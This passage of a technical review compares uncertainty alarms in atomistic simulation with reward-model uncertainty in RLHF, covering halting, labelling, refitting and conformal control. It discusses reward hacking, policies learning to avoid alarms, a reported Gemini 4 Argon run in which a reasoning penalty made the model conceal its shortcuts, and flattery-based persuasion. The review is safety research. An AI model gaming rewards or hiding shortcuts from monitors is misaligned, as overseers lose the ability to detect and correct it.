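The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it often stopped training too soon because it guards against the worst true reward that θ allows. The average loss of true reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the type of environment.

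If θ is too small, the protection can disappear. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the training data or from expert judgements, but this is hard for a reward model whose accuracy on unfamiliar responses is in doubt. Because θ is a single angle, it also does not show which responses need labels.

Karwowski and colleagues also describe a version in which an oracle supplies a more accurate reward and a smaller θ at each stopping point, and training then continues. They prove that this process ends at the best policy for the true reward if the oracle's errors shrink to zero, but they report no experiments with it.

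*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) later applied early stopping to a language model, halting the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when a detector called MOP indicated reward hacking. With GPT-4 as the judge, the stopped policy had a much higher win rate than one from standard training, and also beat one trained with a KL penalty. The method halted the whole run but did not collect new labels afterward.

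Developers can also stop a run on direct evidence of declining quality. *EvalStop* (2026) does this using scores on separate evaluation tasks. In a simulated training platform with healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of its stops were correct, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs. It has not yet been tested on real training records. Such a rule resembles the direct DFT checks that Schaaf and colleagues used late in training, and it can detect errors that all members of a committee share.

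### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The routing method of Xu and colleagues is the closest tested counterpart to calling DFT. When their pairwise reward model's uncertainty is above a threshold, the program sends the two responses to DeepSeek-R1, a larger language model that reasons before giving a verdict. Such a judge may not deserve as much trust as DFT.

The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, generated four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. A response's advantage was its average predicted lead over the other three. Suppose the reward model predicts leads of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, which gives an advantage of 1.17, but the prediction of 2.0 is uncertain. If the judge prefers the other response in that pair, the program replaces 2.0 with a fixed negative value. With a value of −2.94, which corresponds to a 5% chance of winning, the advantage becomes −0.48 and training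 makes the response less likely.

Xu and colleagues compared this method with sending similar numbers of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table gives the trained policies' win rates on two benchmarks of open-ended questions. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Share of pairs | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% |
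| Uncertain | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% |
| Uncertain | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% |
| Random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% |
| Uncertain | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% |

Choosing uncertain pairs did better than choosing random ones in every comparison on these benchmarks, but the differences are small and the results have no error bars. On Arena-Hard, sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge did worse than using no judge. Either occasional verdicts from the judge can disrupt training, or chance differences between runs exceed a percentage point.

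The evidence is stronger for the reward model's own accuracy. On RewardBench, sending the 274 most uncertain pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%. Random routing needed 1,270 pairs to reach 89.1% and took more than twice as long.

The judge's verdicts affected the policy updates but were not used to train the reward model. In a simulation, DFT calls become rarer as the potential improves. Here the reward model stays the same, so similar responses will trigger calls to the judge again. Xu and colleagues describe retraining on the verdicts as a natural extension. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people, which would be much slower. In their benchmark tests, the judge could handle 200 requests a minute. At that rate, the 21,363 calls behind the 18.3% row would take less than two hours.

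### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers have long retrained reward models on fresh comparisons, usually on a schedule rather than in response to an alarm. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of this process with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs of answers, and they trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

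Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at those divergences.

Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse at high divergence. It had no more data than the first-round model, so the improvement came from labelling the responses of a more recent policy. This supports collecting new labels on the policy's responses as it changes, although the team did not test whether timing this by an uncertainty signal would work better than a fixed schedule.

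Restarting each new round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When the team continued training the latest policy, that policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with a newly trained reward model. Starting from a blend of the latest policy and the policy that had begun the round helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs. A developer who halts late may therefore have to discard much of the training.

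A refit can also reuse old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives old comparisons more weight if the current policy is likely to produce their responses. Refitting several times during training led to a higher final reward, while standard training stagnated. But reweighting adds no information about kinds of responses that are missing from the old comparisons.

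Another method, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), doesn't require pausing policy training. It gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, so that the scores can adapt as the policy changes. The paper describes a run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) alternated between labelling and training most continuously, updating the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy after every batch of 64 labelled comparisons. Uncertainty estimates from a committee of reward heads guided the choice of responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. The labels came from a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, not directly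 from people.

Earlier algorithms of this continuous kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues remedied this by adding a small positive constant to their training signal, which was the predicted chance that a response wins, minus one half. They also separately tried returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse and lowering the learning rate, but both gave worse policies. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore reflects several changes, only one of which is the use of uncertainty.

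### Choosing which comparisons to label

When a run halts, the developer has to choose which responses to label, and the most uncertain pair is not always the best choice. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, and a committee predicted each response's score and its uncertainty. A selection rule then picked two responses for a judge model to compare. The team used the comparisons to train a policy directly and, separately, a reward model.

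| Pair selected | Policy's gain over the starting model | Reward model's gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By this standard, selecting the most uncertain comparison was worse than random selection for the policy and no better for the reward model. They think comparisons between responses with a large gap in quality work better because their labels are less noisy.

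Melikidze and colleagues trained better policies on 5,000 to 10,000 well-selected comparisons than on 60,000 random ones, so they needed at most a sixth of the labels. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively selected comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection. The reward-model figure is more relevant to a halted run, because the new labels are used to refit the reward model. Neither figure includes the computing time for generating 30 responses per prompt.

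Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead favour comparisons whose winner is unclear. They would label a pair whose predicted difference in reward lies between −0.2 and 0.3 before one whose difference lies between 0.5 and 3, because the second pair's winner is already known despite the wider interval. Their method needed fewer labels than existing ones to predict winners equally well, but policy training also uses the size of the difference. Near-ties can also take many labels to settle. If the true difference is 0.1, the better response wins only 52.5% of the time, and identifying it with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 labels on that pair alone.

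The source of the two responses also matters. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good response and two equally bad ones. If the policy comes to favour the bad ones and both responses in each comparison come from the policy, the labels will only compare the bad responses with each other and provide no information about the good one.

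Li and Yan prove that one existing algorithm has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck this way. If the largest possible reward is ten times the strength β of the KL penalty, the algorithm stays stuck for about 11,000 rounds. They recommend comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their analysis covers a simplified setting without prompts, and they report no language-model experiments.

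Developers can also steer the policy towards uncertain responses, as Kulichenko and colleagues do with atoms. Some algorithms try this by adding a bonus when they train the reward model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that a common form of this bonus has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. With some other penalties, it favours responses that the starting model already produces often. The paper's corrected bonus increased the sampling of rare responses and generally improved the trained policies.

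### What a refit changes

After a refit, a simulation program computes new forces, and the atoms move according to them at the next step. A policy changes more slowly because its parameters still reflect all the updates made under the old reward model.

The refit first changes the policy's target. If the KL penalty is weak, even a small correction to a padded answer's score can make that answer far less likely under the new target.

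The policy may take a long time to reach this new target. Suppose it now pads 99.9% of its answers, and the program draws 16 answers per prompt. Only 1.6% of these groups of 16 will contain an answer without padding. In the other groups, the program compares padded answers only with each other, so the corrected score gives the policy almost no push towards unpadded ones. This may be one reason Wolf and colleagues could not recover overoptimised policies.

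Scores from before and after a refit also can't be compared directly, because a refit can shift all of a prompt's scores by a constant. Suppose a checkpoint averages 3.0 under the old reward model, and a later checkpoint averages 2.2 under the new one. If the new model gives the earlier checkpoint's answers an average of 1.5, the policy has improved by 0.7 according to the new model, even though the training log shows a fall. The developer therefore needs to store each checkpoint's answers to the same prompts and rescore them all after every refit.

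Rescoring does not make the comparison independent, because the later policy has trained against the new reward model and may exploit its errors. Asghari and colleagues used 1,000 separate prompts to choose settings and checkpoints, and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. Their simulated rater, which stayed the same throughout, compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model.

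If each round's KL penalty measures divergence from the policy that began the round, the penalty can stay small while the policy moves further from the original model. Developers who continue training from a recent policy should therefore also track how far training has moved the policy from the original model.

### The complete loop

Together, these parts suggest the following procedure:

1. Save the policy and the reward model as a checkpoint.
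2. Generate several responses to each prompt in a batch.
3. Predict the difference in reward between each response and a reference answer to the same prompt, with its uncertainty.
4. If the uncertainty is below a lower limit, use the prediction. Otherwise, save the pair for labelling and leave the response out of the update.
5. If the share of responses above an upper limit is too large, halt before the update. Otherwise, update the policy and return to step 1.
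6. During a halt, select varied pairs from the saved ones, add some random pairs, and have people or a stronger judge compare the responses.
7. Refit the reward model on all the comparisons, old and new, and recalculate both limits.
8. Rescore the stored answers from each checkpoint, check them with an independent measure, and resume from the latest checkpoint before quality fell.
9. Stop collecting labels when a whole run finishes without crossing the upper limit.

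The loop collects labels in batches because people cannot answer within seconds. The random pairs in step 6 are used to measure the reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses, which uncertain pairs alone cannot measure. The table gives the evidence from language-model training for each step.

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predict differences with uncertainty | Tested | Xu and colleagues |
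| Save pairs above a lower limit for later labelling | Untested | Xu and colleagues used a threshold, but judged pairs at once |
| Halt the run on an alarm | Tested with another detector | *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* |
| Select informative pairs | Tested when building datasets | Melikidze and colleagues |
| Refit on old and new comparisons | Tested on a fixed schedule | Wolf and colleagues |
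| Recalculate the limits after a refit | Untested | Relative thresholds in simulations |
| Resume from an earlier policy | Tested, with mixed results | Wolf and colleagues; Asghari and colleagues |
| Stop labelling after a run without a halt | Untested | Training of potentials |

No published experiment appears to have combined all these steps. Asghari and colleagues come closest, since they repeatedly label, refit and continue training, and use uncertainty to choose which responses to label. But they request one label for every prompt, however certain the reward model is, so uncertainty doesn't affect when they request labels.

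A direct test would compare alarm-triggered labelling with labelling at fixed intervals, as Podryabinkin and Shapeev did for lithium, but with the same number of labels in each scheme.

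## What optimisation does to an uncertainty alarm

A simulation that runs long enough collects in configurations whose energy the potential underestimates, and the same formula describes how a policy collects in responses that the reward model overrates. A common objection to using halting rules from simulations for reward models is that policy training searches for the reward model's mistakes, while a simulation does not search for the potential's mistakes. This objection holds for a single simulation step but not for a long run.

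### Errors that attract atoms and policies

A long simulation at temperature T visits each configuration with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the predicted energy and kT is the thermal energy. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same exponential form, π₀e^(r/β). The negative energy −E therefore corresponds to the reward r, kT to β, and the number of configurations of a given kind to the starting model's probability π₀.

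The formulas match because both distributions solve the same problem. Among all distributions p, the thermal one has the lowest free energy,

⟨E⟩ + kT⟨log p⟩

and the best policy has the highest value of

⟨r⟩ − β⟨log(π/π₀)⟩

If r = −E, β = kT and π₀ is constant, the second expression is the negative of the first, up to a constant.

At 300 K, kT is about 0.026 eV. If a potential puts a configuration's energy 0.5 eV too low, the configuration's weight rises by a factor of e^19.3, or about 2.5 × 10⁸. Similarly, at β = 0.1, a reward that is too high by 2 raises a response's weight by a factor of e^20, or about 4.9 × 10⁸.

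An error in the other direction divides the weight by the same factor, so the simulation almost never visits the configuration and the alarm has almost no chance to flag it. Kang and colleagues found both kinds of error, a false minimum in silver gallium selenide and a missing minimum in copper iodide. Similarly, a policy trained on a reward model's scores produces too many of the responses the model overrates and stops producing those it underrates, so labels collected from the policy's output mostly correct overestimates.

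Imbalzano and colleagues estimate how much such errors distort a simulation's averages. They run one simulation with the committee's mean potential, then reweight its configurations, as they do after a refit, to get the averages for each member's potential. In a test on water, the result matched a separate simulation with that member's potential. The same check would be hard to do for a policy. If one reward model's scores typically differ from the committee's mean by 0.3 and β is 0.1, the difference is 3β. Almost none of the sample would remain effective, as with potentials that differ by 3kT.

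### Where the correspondence ends

The formulas describe where a simulation or a policy ends up, but not how it gets there. Atoms move in small steps under smooth forces and have to cross any barrier between them and a false minimum. At 300 K, atoms that attempt to cross a 0.5 eV barrier every 0.1 picoseconds take about 25 microseconds on average to succeed, which is 50 times the total length of Podryabinkin and Shapeev's lithium test.

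Small steps also give an alarm many chances to go off. An atom moving at 500 metres per second takes 200 femtoseconds to travel 1 Å, so a program that checks every femtosecond computes the uncertainty 200 times over that distance. A policy writes each response from the beginning, so it can produce a very different response without first producing intermediate ones. It also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a single update can spread a habit that earns high scores on one kind of question to other kinds.

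The most important difference is that a policy can learn to avoid the alarm. When a simulation halts for DFT, the new data change the potential, but the atoms' motion is not optimised to avoid alarms. When an uncertainty penalty lowers a response's reward, training makes that response less likely and shifts probability towards responses that the alarm did not flag, which include both sound responses and undetected errors.

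Some simulations are also pushed towards configurations with low estimated uncertainty. In the fallback method of Imbalzano and colleagues, the energy depends on the spread of the committee's predictions, so the forces include a term for how that spread changes as the atoms move. Where the learned correction lowers the energy, this term pushes the atoms towards configurations on which the predictions agree. This is useful when agreement indicates accuracy, but it also favours configurations on which all the members make the same mistake.

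### One missed response in a million

A short calculation shows how much a good alarm can leave behind. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's responses is false, meaning that the reward model scores it 20β above an ordinary sound response although it is no better. An alarm removes 99% of the false responses and leaves one in a million. At the optimum, their weight relative to the sound responses is

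10⁻⁶ × e^20 ≈ 485

The policy would therefore give a false response 99.8% of the time. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example. Where β changes, the size of the error in the score stays the same.

| Case | False responses per sound response |
|---|---|
| No alarm | 48,500 |
| Alarm removes 99% | 485 |
| Alarm removes 99.99% | 4.85 |
| Alarm removes 99%, β doubled | 0.022 |
| Alarm removes 99%, new labels halve the overestimate | 0.022 |
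| Alarm removes 99%, no response may become more than 1,000 times as likely as at the start | 0.001 |

Removing 99% of the false responses has the same effect on the rest of the calculation as lowering their scores by β log 100, or 4.6β, which is small compared with an overestimate of 20β. Halving the overestimate helps far more, because it changes the exponent. This is a reason to use alarms to obtain labels and refit the reward model, as simulation programs refit a potential.

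A limit on average divergence protects less than a limit on each response. To reach the 485-to-1 result, the policy needs a KL divergence of about 13.8 from the starting model after the alarm's removals. A cap of 1 on the KL divergence would still let false responses make up as much as 9.5% of the output, because the policy could use the whole allowance on them. With the 1,000-fold per-response limit in the table, they could not exceed 0.1%. That limit would also restrict how much more often the policy could give a rare response that was truly excellent.

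The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that training reaches the optimum. If each training step produces 1,024 responses, a response with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 1,000 steps, so many runs would end before training reinforced it often. However, training can gradually exploit an error such as overrated length, starting from common responses, and Wolf and colleagues' policies reached KL divergences above 200.

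The example also leaves out real improvements. Suppose 1 in 100 responses is better than an ordinary one and correctly scores 15β higher. After optimisation, these responses outnumber ordinary ones by about 32,700 to 1, and false responses make up only 1.5% of the output. Doubling β with the scores unchanged would lower the false share to about 0.1%, but would raise the ordinary share from almost none to about 5%.

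Random errors in the score have a similar but milder effect. If a response's error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average weight rises as if its reward were higher by σ²/(2β). The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) subtracts exactly this amount. With σ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the errors multiply the average weight by about 270,000, and the penalty cancels this increase. If the committee's estimate of σ is half the true value, the penalty is a quarter of the necessary size, and the average weight is still about 12,000 times too high. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* calls calibration essential at this value of λ, and suggests that a hand-tuned λ may be compensating for miscalibration.

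### An alarm outside the reward

The same alarm is much more useful if it only monitors the run, so that flagged responses keep their scores and stay in the updates. Flagged and missed false responses then become more common together, with 99 flagged for each one missed. Suppose the alarm also flags 1% of ordinary responses, and the run halts when 2% of all responses are flagged. At that point, flagged false responses make up about 1% of the output and missed ones about 0.01%.

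With a penalty that removes flagged responses, the alarm rate instead stays low while responses with undetected errors come to dominate. A falling alarm rate can therefore mean either that the policy has returned to responses the reward model scores accurately, or that the remaining errors are ones the alarm cannot detect. When Coste and colleagues penalised variance, disagreement grew much less and the gold score improved, which supports the first explanation in their experiment, though the alarm rate alone could not have distinguished between the two.

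Monitoring lets the policy learn from doubtful scores until the halt, after which the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint. The loop at the end of the previous section avoids that damage by leaving flagged responses out of the updates, but this also keeps them from becoming common enough to trigger the halt. Because the loop labels random pairs only during a halt, a run that never halts would have none labelled. The loop therefore also needs random checks between halts.

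Halting also selects for undetected errors to some extent if the developer keeps restarting until the alarm stays silent. Suppose half of all runs are sound, 45% go wrong and trigger the alarm, and 5% go wrong without triggering it. Restarting after each alarm leaves the developer with a bad run about 9% of the time, compared with 50% without the alarm. Restarting removes detected failures but does not make undetected ones more common relative to sound runs. A reward penalty applied over thousands of updates can. Halting loses this advantage if the developer adjusts the training settings after each halt specifically to keep the alarm silent.

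### Calibration after the policy changes

In the earlier example, conformal intervals covered 95% of ordinary cases and 45% of unusual ones, or 90% overall. If training raises the share of unusual responses to half, coverage falls to 70%, even though the reward model and the intervals are unchanged. Coverage within each group can fall too, because training favours responses whose scores are too high.

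Pan and colleagues calibrate their intervals once, on held-out data from before policy training, and reuse that calibration at every update. They warn that severe distribution shift could make the intervals less reliable and leave recalibration during training to future work.

Statisticians call this problem feedback covariate shift. The data determine the new policy, which then determines the next data. Reweighting can correct for part of it. Suppose people check 1,000 responses from an old policy and find violations in 18 of 900 plain responses and 30 of 100 padded ones, an overall rate of 4.8%. A new policy pads half its responses, so each padded response gets a weight of 5 and each plain one a weight of 5/9. The estimated violation rate is (18 × 5/9 + 30 × 5)/1,000, or 16%.

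This estimate works for a policy chosen in advance, but choosing a policy by its estimate introduces a bias. If 20 candidate policies all have a true violation rate of 6%, estimated independently with a typical error of 1 percentage point, each has a 16% chance of appearing to meet a 5% limit. The chance that at least one appears to meet it is 97%.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, correct for this choice. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how much more likely the new policy can make any response:

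1. Collect responses from the safe policy and record which ones violate a constraint.
2. For each possible limit c on the probability ratio, estimate the violation rate by reweighting, and add an allowance for the worst possible result on the next response.
3. Starting from the safest limit, raise c only as long as every limit tried so far meets the user's tolerance.
4. When the policy is in use, reject some of its proposed responses so that the accepted ones respect the limit.

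Under the allowance in step 2, the permitted change depends on the number of labels. In the simplest case, with n labelled responses from the safe policy and no violations among them, the allowance is about c/(n + c). A tolerance of 5% then permits a c of about 53 with 1,000 labels and about 5,300 with 100,000. The KL divergence cannot exceed log c, so it can grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues' law for useful optimisation has the same dependence.

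This limit is tight for language models because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A limit of 53 would allow an average increase of 2% per token.

The guarantee also covers only the expected violation rate. If half of all calibration sets led to a policy with a 1% rate and half to one with a 9% rate, the average would meet a 5% tolerance, but half the policies would exceed it. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit the probability of choosing a policy that exceeds the tolerance. It estimates the most that any candidate's risk could have been underestimated, adds that amount to every risk estimate, and considers only candidates that still meet the tolerance. Its guarantee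 holds in the limit of many rounds.

Repeated updates also make the weights hard to compute exactly. The exact calculation sums over every order in which the policies could have produced the data, and 20 responses have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Guo and colleagues approximate the weights with a table of the probability that each policy gives to each response. They rescale the table's rows and columns in turn until every row and column adds up to 1.

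A threshold can also be updated directly as the policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats each threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data, and adds an offset for the next policy. The method behind *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) adjusts the threshold after each observed result. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, the standard rule widens the threshold by 0.045 after a miss and narrows it by 0.005 otherwise. These changes cancel out when one interval in ten misses. This controls the long-run miss rate, but misses can still come in bursts.

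All these methods need the true outcome for at least some responses. If the reward model supplied the outcomes, the guarantee would apply to its scores rather than to the quality that people judge.

### The Gemini 4 Argon case

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published on 13 October 2026, describes the safety work on a new language model and reports a related case. In an earlier, small training run, a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks, which earn the reward without doing the task as intended, had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

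Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

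If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those features, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in terms would greatly overstate the drop in openly discussed shortcuts. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though shortcuts had become more common.

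In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty caused the decline in discussion. The comparison does not show that the penalty also caused the 26% increase, and it rests on one small run and one control.

Google's run involved no reward-model uncertainty, so it does not test uncertainty penalties. A model can take a shortcut with or without mentioning it, so training can remove the mention and leave the shortcut, as it did in that run. An uncertainty estimate, by contrast, depends on the response itself. If the unusual feature that raises the uncertainty also earns the false reward, removing it removes both, and the penalty works as intended. If different features are responsible, a penalty could lower the uncertainty estimate and leave the error. How often this is the case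 in reward models is an open empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether uncertainty is estimated with a committee or by distance in an embedding.

### Audits, new detectors and limits

Random audits of accepted responses can reveal errors that the alarm misses. An audit would need about 3 million labels for a 95% chance of finding a response that occurs once in a million, but such a response does little harm until it becomes common. The same chance takes 300 labels when the response makes up 1% of the output, and 29 when it makes up 10%.

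Suppose the share of accepted responses that are false doubles every 10 updates, and auditors check 30 random accepted responses when that share is 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. The chance that at least one of the 120 is false is 99%. The auditors have to choose responses independently of the alarm, and their results should not enter the reward directly, or the policy could learn from the audit too. The audit also works only if the auditors can recognise a false response.

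Developers can use the audited errors to retrain the detector. In the example with an overestimate of 20β, a second detector that caught 99% of the first one's misses would reduce the ratio from 485 to 4.85, and a similar third detector would reduce it to about 0.05. These reductions require each detector to fail on different responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that using different seeds or models does not guarantee this. A new detector trained on the policy's recent mistakes is more likely to fail on different responses than another copy trained on the old data. Refitting the reward model on the same audits reduces the overestimate itself.

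Limiting divergence slows the growth of missed errors and gives audits time to find them. In experiments on biomolecule design, Prinster and colleagues found that a moderate limit could even improve results, because the policy wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs. The benefit may not last if a developer later relaxes the limit. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on stored data led to more reward hacking when reasoning models later trained on their own responses. A policy that has passed its audits under a tight limit therefore needs new audits when the limit changes.

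## Reference calculations compared with human judgement

Stopping to ask for a label helps only if the label is more reliable than the prediction it replaces, and DFT labels usually are. Repeated calculations on the same atoms agree closely, and the forces have a physical unit, eV/Å. The calculation also doesn't use the potential's training set, so the procedure is the same for a melted crystal as for the solid the potential was trained on. Human judgement has these properties to a lesser degree.

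### How repeatable DFT is

In *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025) recomputed forces from several large training datasets. Forces from two DFT programs with tight numerical settings typically differed by 1.5 meV/Å. The best general-purpose potentials have errors of about 10 meV/Å, so a careful DFT calculation is precise enough to correct them.

Published labels are often less accurate because their producers used looser settings to save time. The typical error was 33.2 meV/Å in a sample from the ANI-1x dataset, compared with 1.7 meV/Å in one from SPICE. A nonzero net force reveals some of these errors, since the forces on an isolated molecule must add up to zero. In the part of ANI-1x with the larger basis set, only 0.1% of configurations had a net force below 1 meV/Å per atom. Errors that cancel, such as +20 meV/Å on one atom and −20 meV/Å on another, don't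 change the net force, but rerunning DFT with tighter settings corrects those too.

### Errors that better settings do not remove

DFT approximates part of the electrons' energy with a formula called a functional, and different functionals give different answers. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compares PBE, a widely used functional, with experimental data and reports errors of 0.18 eV per atom for the energy needed to split molecules into atoms and 0.26 eV per atom for solids. These errors are seven to ten times the thermal energy at room temperature. Errors in the energy difference between two similar structures are usually much smaller, because most of the error cancels.

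A potential that imitated PBE perfectly would reproduce these errors, and the predictions of a committee trained on PBE would agree despite them. Kellner and colleagues therefore trained five potentials on different functionals and versions of functionals. They combined the predictions with weights that add up to 1, and fitted the range of plausible weights to data on 222 molecules and 44 solids. The spread of the combined predictions then estimates the error relative to experiment instead of DFT.

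They tested this on the densities of 21 liquids, which they had not used to fit the weights. The spread was generally larger where the error was larger. The central prediction had a typical error of 0.44 g/cm³, which matched the best of the five potentials and was lower than the PBE potential's 0.56. For the energies of solids, however, the smallest uncertainties were about half as large as they should have been.

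DFT's accuracy varies between systems even when the procedure is the same. Three of the five potentials failed on liquid arsenic because their functionals leave out dispersion, a weak attraction between atoms. Researchers who suspect such an error can use a more accurate method. *Upscaling DFT-trained machine-learning interatomic potential toward Quantum Monte Carlo accuracy* (2026) describes how to retune a DFT-trained potential towards quantum Monte Carlo, which is more accurate but much slower. Experiments provide a further check, although some of the measurements that Kellner and colleagues used are doubtful. Human preferences have no agreed series of increasingly accurate references. The nearest equivalents are giving raters more time, using raters with more expertise and having raters discuss their judgements.

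### Disagreement between people and within one person

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides errors in human labels into three parts: the difficulty of the item, lasting differences between people, and inconsistency within one person. Only the difficulty of the item has a counterpart in DFT with fixed settings.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistent people were with their own earlier judgements. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to stored personal information and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones. With only ten people, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

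Suppose a person has a usual favourite in each pair and picks it with probability p. Two judgements then match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 68% when p is 80%. On this simple model, one judgement in five goes against the person's own usual preference.

Disagreement increases when different people label the same item. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the data points. The choice of labellers also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines labels from ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts, and reports large disagreement on individual items, but the tested models ranked in the same order under both groups' labels. Such differences average out in a benchmark, but a reward model learns from the individual labels.

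Averaging also hides how raters disagree, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out. A response averages 3 out of 5 if every rater gives it a 3, but also if half give it a 1 and half give it a 5. In the second case, the developer has to decide whose preference the policy should follow, and more labels cannot settle that.

### Answers that people misjudge

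Unlike disagreement, a mistake that most raters share does not show up in the data, and adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of 25 only 15% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which this effect appeared in the conditions where the share of positive cases was most extreme.

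Persuasive answers to difficult questions could produce such mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Students answered 47% of them correctly in a preliminary test, slightly worse than guessing. Other participants answered the questions and then discussed some of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

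When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed assistants with a record of correct advice 67% of the time and those with a record of wrong advice 21% of the time. Without this feedback, assistants with a record of wrong advice persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for those with a record of correct advice. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in persuading participants.

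Raters usually get no such feedback, so a policy that gains reward by sounding convincing could mislead them in the same way. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard, and their participants held conversations instead of comparing finished answers.

Raters may also lack the knowledge a task requires. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that annotators may not be experts in all the maths and coding problems they judge, and that even trained annotators often could not decide which response was better. When language models labelled responses with human guidance, their labels matched a set of carefully made human labels better than those produced by people alone or models alone.

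### Labels where the reward model is uncertain

If people judge worst where the reward model is most uncertain, the labels collected at each halt would be unusually poor. No published study appears to have directly measured whether they do, but several have measured something close to it.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended questions. Leading reward models' scores matched the average rating less closely when raters disagreed more. This may be partly because an average of conflicting ratings is less precise, so even a perfect model would match it less closely. The comparison measures the reward models' accuracy, not their stated uncertainty.

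*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores. This distribution had several peaks more often where human ratings disagreed more. For image classifiers, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement. These results suggest that the cases that are hard for models only partly overlap with those that are hard for people.

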